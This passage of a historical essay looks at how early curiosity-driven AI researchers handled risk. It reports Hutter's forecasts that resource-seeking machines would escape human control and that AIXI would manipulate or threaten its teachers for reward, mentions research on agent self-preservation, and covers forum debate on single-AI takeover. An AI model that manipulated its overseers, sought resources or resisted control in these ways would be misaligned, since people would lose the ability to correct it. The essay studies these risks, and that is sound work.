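Hutter thought people could watch an inward explosion from a safe distance, although they would soon stop understanding it. An outward explosion would be "a threat to outsiders". People would compete for resources with far more capable machines and would probably have no option but to flee. Eventually the machines might expand at close to the speed of light, and nobody could escape. Schmidhuber forecast instead that the machines would be the ones to leave.

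Hutter also gave a reason to expect machines to want more resources even if nobody designed them to. AIs that try to acquire computing power will tend to get more of it, and so will spread at the expense of the others. Suppose two kinds of AI start out in equal numbers. One doubles each period, while the other spends more effort on study and grows by half. After ten periods, the first kind makes up about 95% of the total. Hutter expected the survivors to limit their hostility only where that was in their own interest. He wrote that designers could try out many goals at first, but "ultimately we will lose control".

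Hutter raised curiosity in the paper as one of a series of questions about AIXI. "Curiosity killed the cat and maybe AIXI," he wrote, "or is extra reward for curiosity necessary?" He left this open but had more definite opinions on some of the other questions. He thought AIXI would probably trust a teacher, and would probably also manipulate or threaten teachers to get more reward. Eight years later, he and two colleagues reused the joke about the cat in the title of their paper on agents that explore very thoroughly.

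Hutter called his predictions speculative and proposed no safeguards. He wrote that whether such futures were desirable was "clearly beyond the scope of this article", and he asked whether anyone could beat evolutionary forces at all. He was about as fatalistic as Schmidhuber about control, but he did not reassure his readers.

### Laurent Orseau and Andrew Barto

Laurent Orseau also answered Kruel, and he set out his view of curious agents in his work with Mark Ring, who was at IDSIA. They published two papers at a 2011 conference, one about delusion and survival and the other about self-modification and mortality, so researchers close to Schmidhuber were already asking whether an agent would preserve or rewrite itself. They thought a knowledge-seeking agent "may be best suited" for building general AI. That view was more favorable to curiosity than anything in Legg or Hutter, but it rested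 on a model that included no people.

Andrew Barto helped bring the psychologists' idea of intrinsic motivation into reinforcement learning, a field he founded with Richard Sutton. On 5 March 2025, ACM (2025), the main professional association for computer scientists, announced that the two had won the Turing Award. Barto used the occasion to criticise AI companies for giving software to millions of people without safeguards, according to heise online's *Turing Award winners warn against current AI developments*, which cites the Financial Times. He said this was not good engineering practice and compared it to building a bridge and then having people use it. He said engineers are supposed to limit the harm a technology can do, and he did not see the companies doing so.

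Barto's complaint was about commercial products of every kind, not about curiosity, and it came 14 years after Kruel's first interviews, so it is poor evidence of what he thought in 2011. But his standard is useful for judging laboratory robots because it depends on who is exposed to the machine, and the public was not exposed to the AIBO on its play mat.

### How LessWrong reacted to Schmidhuber

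LessWrong's readers were quicker than most of Kruel's experts to treat Schmidhuber's answers as a safety issue. One reader was shocked that Schmidhuber did not advise against publishing a recipe for self-improving AI, and suspected that academics found secrecy "literally unthinkable". Kruel offered to raise this with Schmidhuber in a second email. Another reader urged caution, because criticism from laymen might put an expert off the whole subject.

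Another reader saw a tension between Schmidhuber's belief in very rapid self-improvement and his expectation of many competing AIs. Publication may reconcile them. If one laboratory keeps its method secret and its AI becomes superhuman in two days, while its nearest rival is a month behind, the first AI has four weeks without competition. Thousands of people could start on the same afternoon if somebody posted the code online. Schmidhuber's argument starts from that assumption, so his varied world of AIs depends on the publication that the first reader wanted researchers to refuse. Secrecy would make it more likely that a single AI took over.

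Others did not believe that Schmidhuber's work was "almost there". His blueprint for a universal AI relies on a search through possible proofs and programs, which requires a constant amount of computation that he called negligible for almost all problems. One reader objected that a brute-force search for a program of up to a megabyte would involve numbers like 2 to the power of a million, which has more than 300,000 digits. Another replied that Schmidhuber knew this perfectly well and liked to present his research "in its sexiest light".

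### Three tests

A researcher does not give a risk too little weight merely because the risk turns out to be real. The objection at issue here is that an agent rewarded for learning has no built-in reason to spare people, and could harm them in pursuit of knowledge or resources. Three tests help to judge how the curiosity researchers dealt with it:

- **Availability:** could they reasonably have been expected to know the objection at the time?
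- **Application:** did it apply to the systems they were building or predicting?
- **Answer:** did they reply to the objection itself, and not to a weaker one?

Schmidhuber heard a version of the objection in person in October 2009, when Yudkowsky questioned him in New York, and Kruel's email followed in 2011. His first papers on curiosity appeared much earlier, in 1990 and 1991. The mathematician I. J. Good had already warned about machines more intelligent than people in 1965, but his general warning was much less specific than an argument about what a curiosity reward leaves out.

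The date matters even more for Oudeyer's group, whose main paper on the robot dog appeared in 2007. Knowledge of the debate was patchy for years afterwards. In August 2011 Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, told a conference in Copenhagen he was concerned that AIs superior to humans would wipe people out. A blogger in the audience described the talk in *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011), wishing for something intelligent to say to Tallinn but admitted knowing little about the topic. Oudeyer's group knew of the worry by October 2017 at the latest, when a journalist asked Oudeyer about it.

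The objection did not apply to Schmidhuber's working systems, which were small and could not have competed with people for resources. But he also forecast superintelligent AIs driven by curiosity, and he told Kruel that his creative machines were part of the work that was nearly ready, so he had to answer the objection for those future machines too. Some readers thought he was exaggerating. If they were right, the danger was further away than he claimed, but his reassurances still covered that more distant future.

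Oudeyer's group made no such forecast. Their robot dog chose its movements one at a time to get the next reward, and had nothing to gain from a plan to seize electricity. The dangers that applied were more ordinary, such as a robot breaking things or hurting someone while trying out its arm. The objection applies more strongly to later proposals, such as machines that choose their own goals in biology experiments, and to agents that plan further ahead.

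Schmidhuber replied often, but his remarks about frogs address whether AIs would want to exterminate people, while the objection is that AIs could do great harm without wanting to. A fair judgement should also consider what he conceded to The Hindu about accidental extinctions and about children smarter than their parents.

Apart from Oudeyer's brief remark in 2017 and the warning about fully independent agents in 2021, his group responded mostly through the agents it designed, such as the teachable ones. The experiments with those teachable agents did not measure safety. How much that counts against the group depends on whether agents that only stacked blocks needed a safety test.
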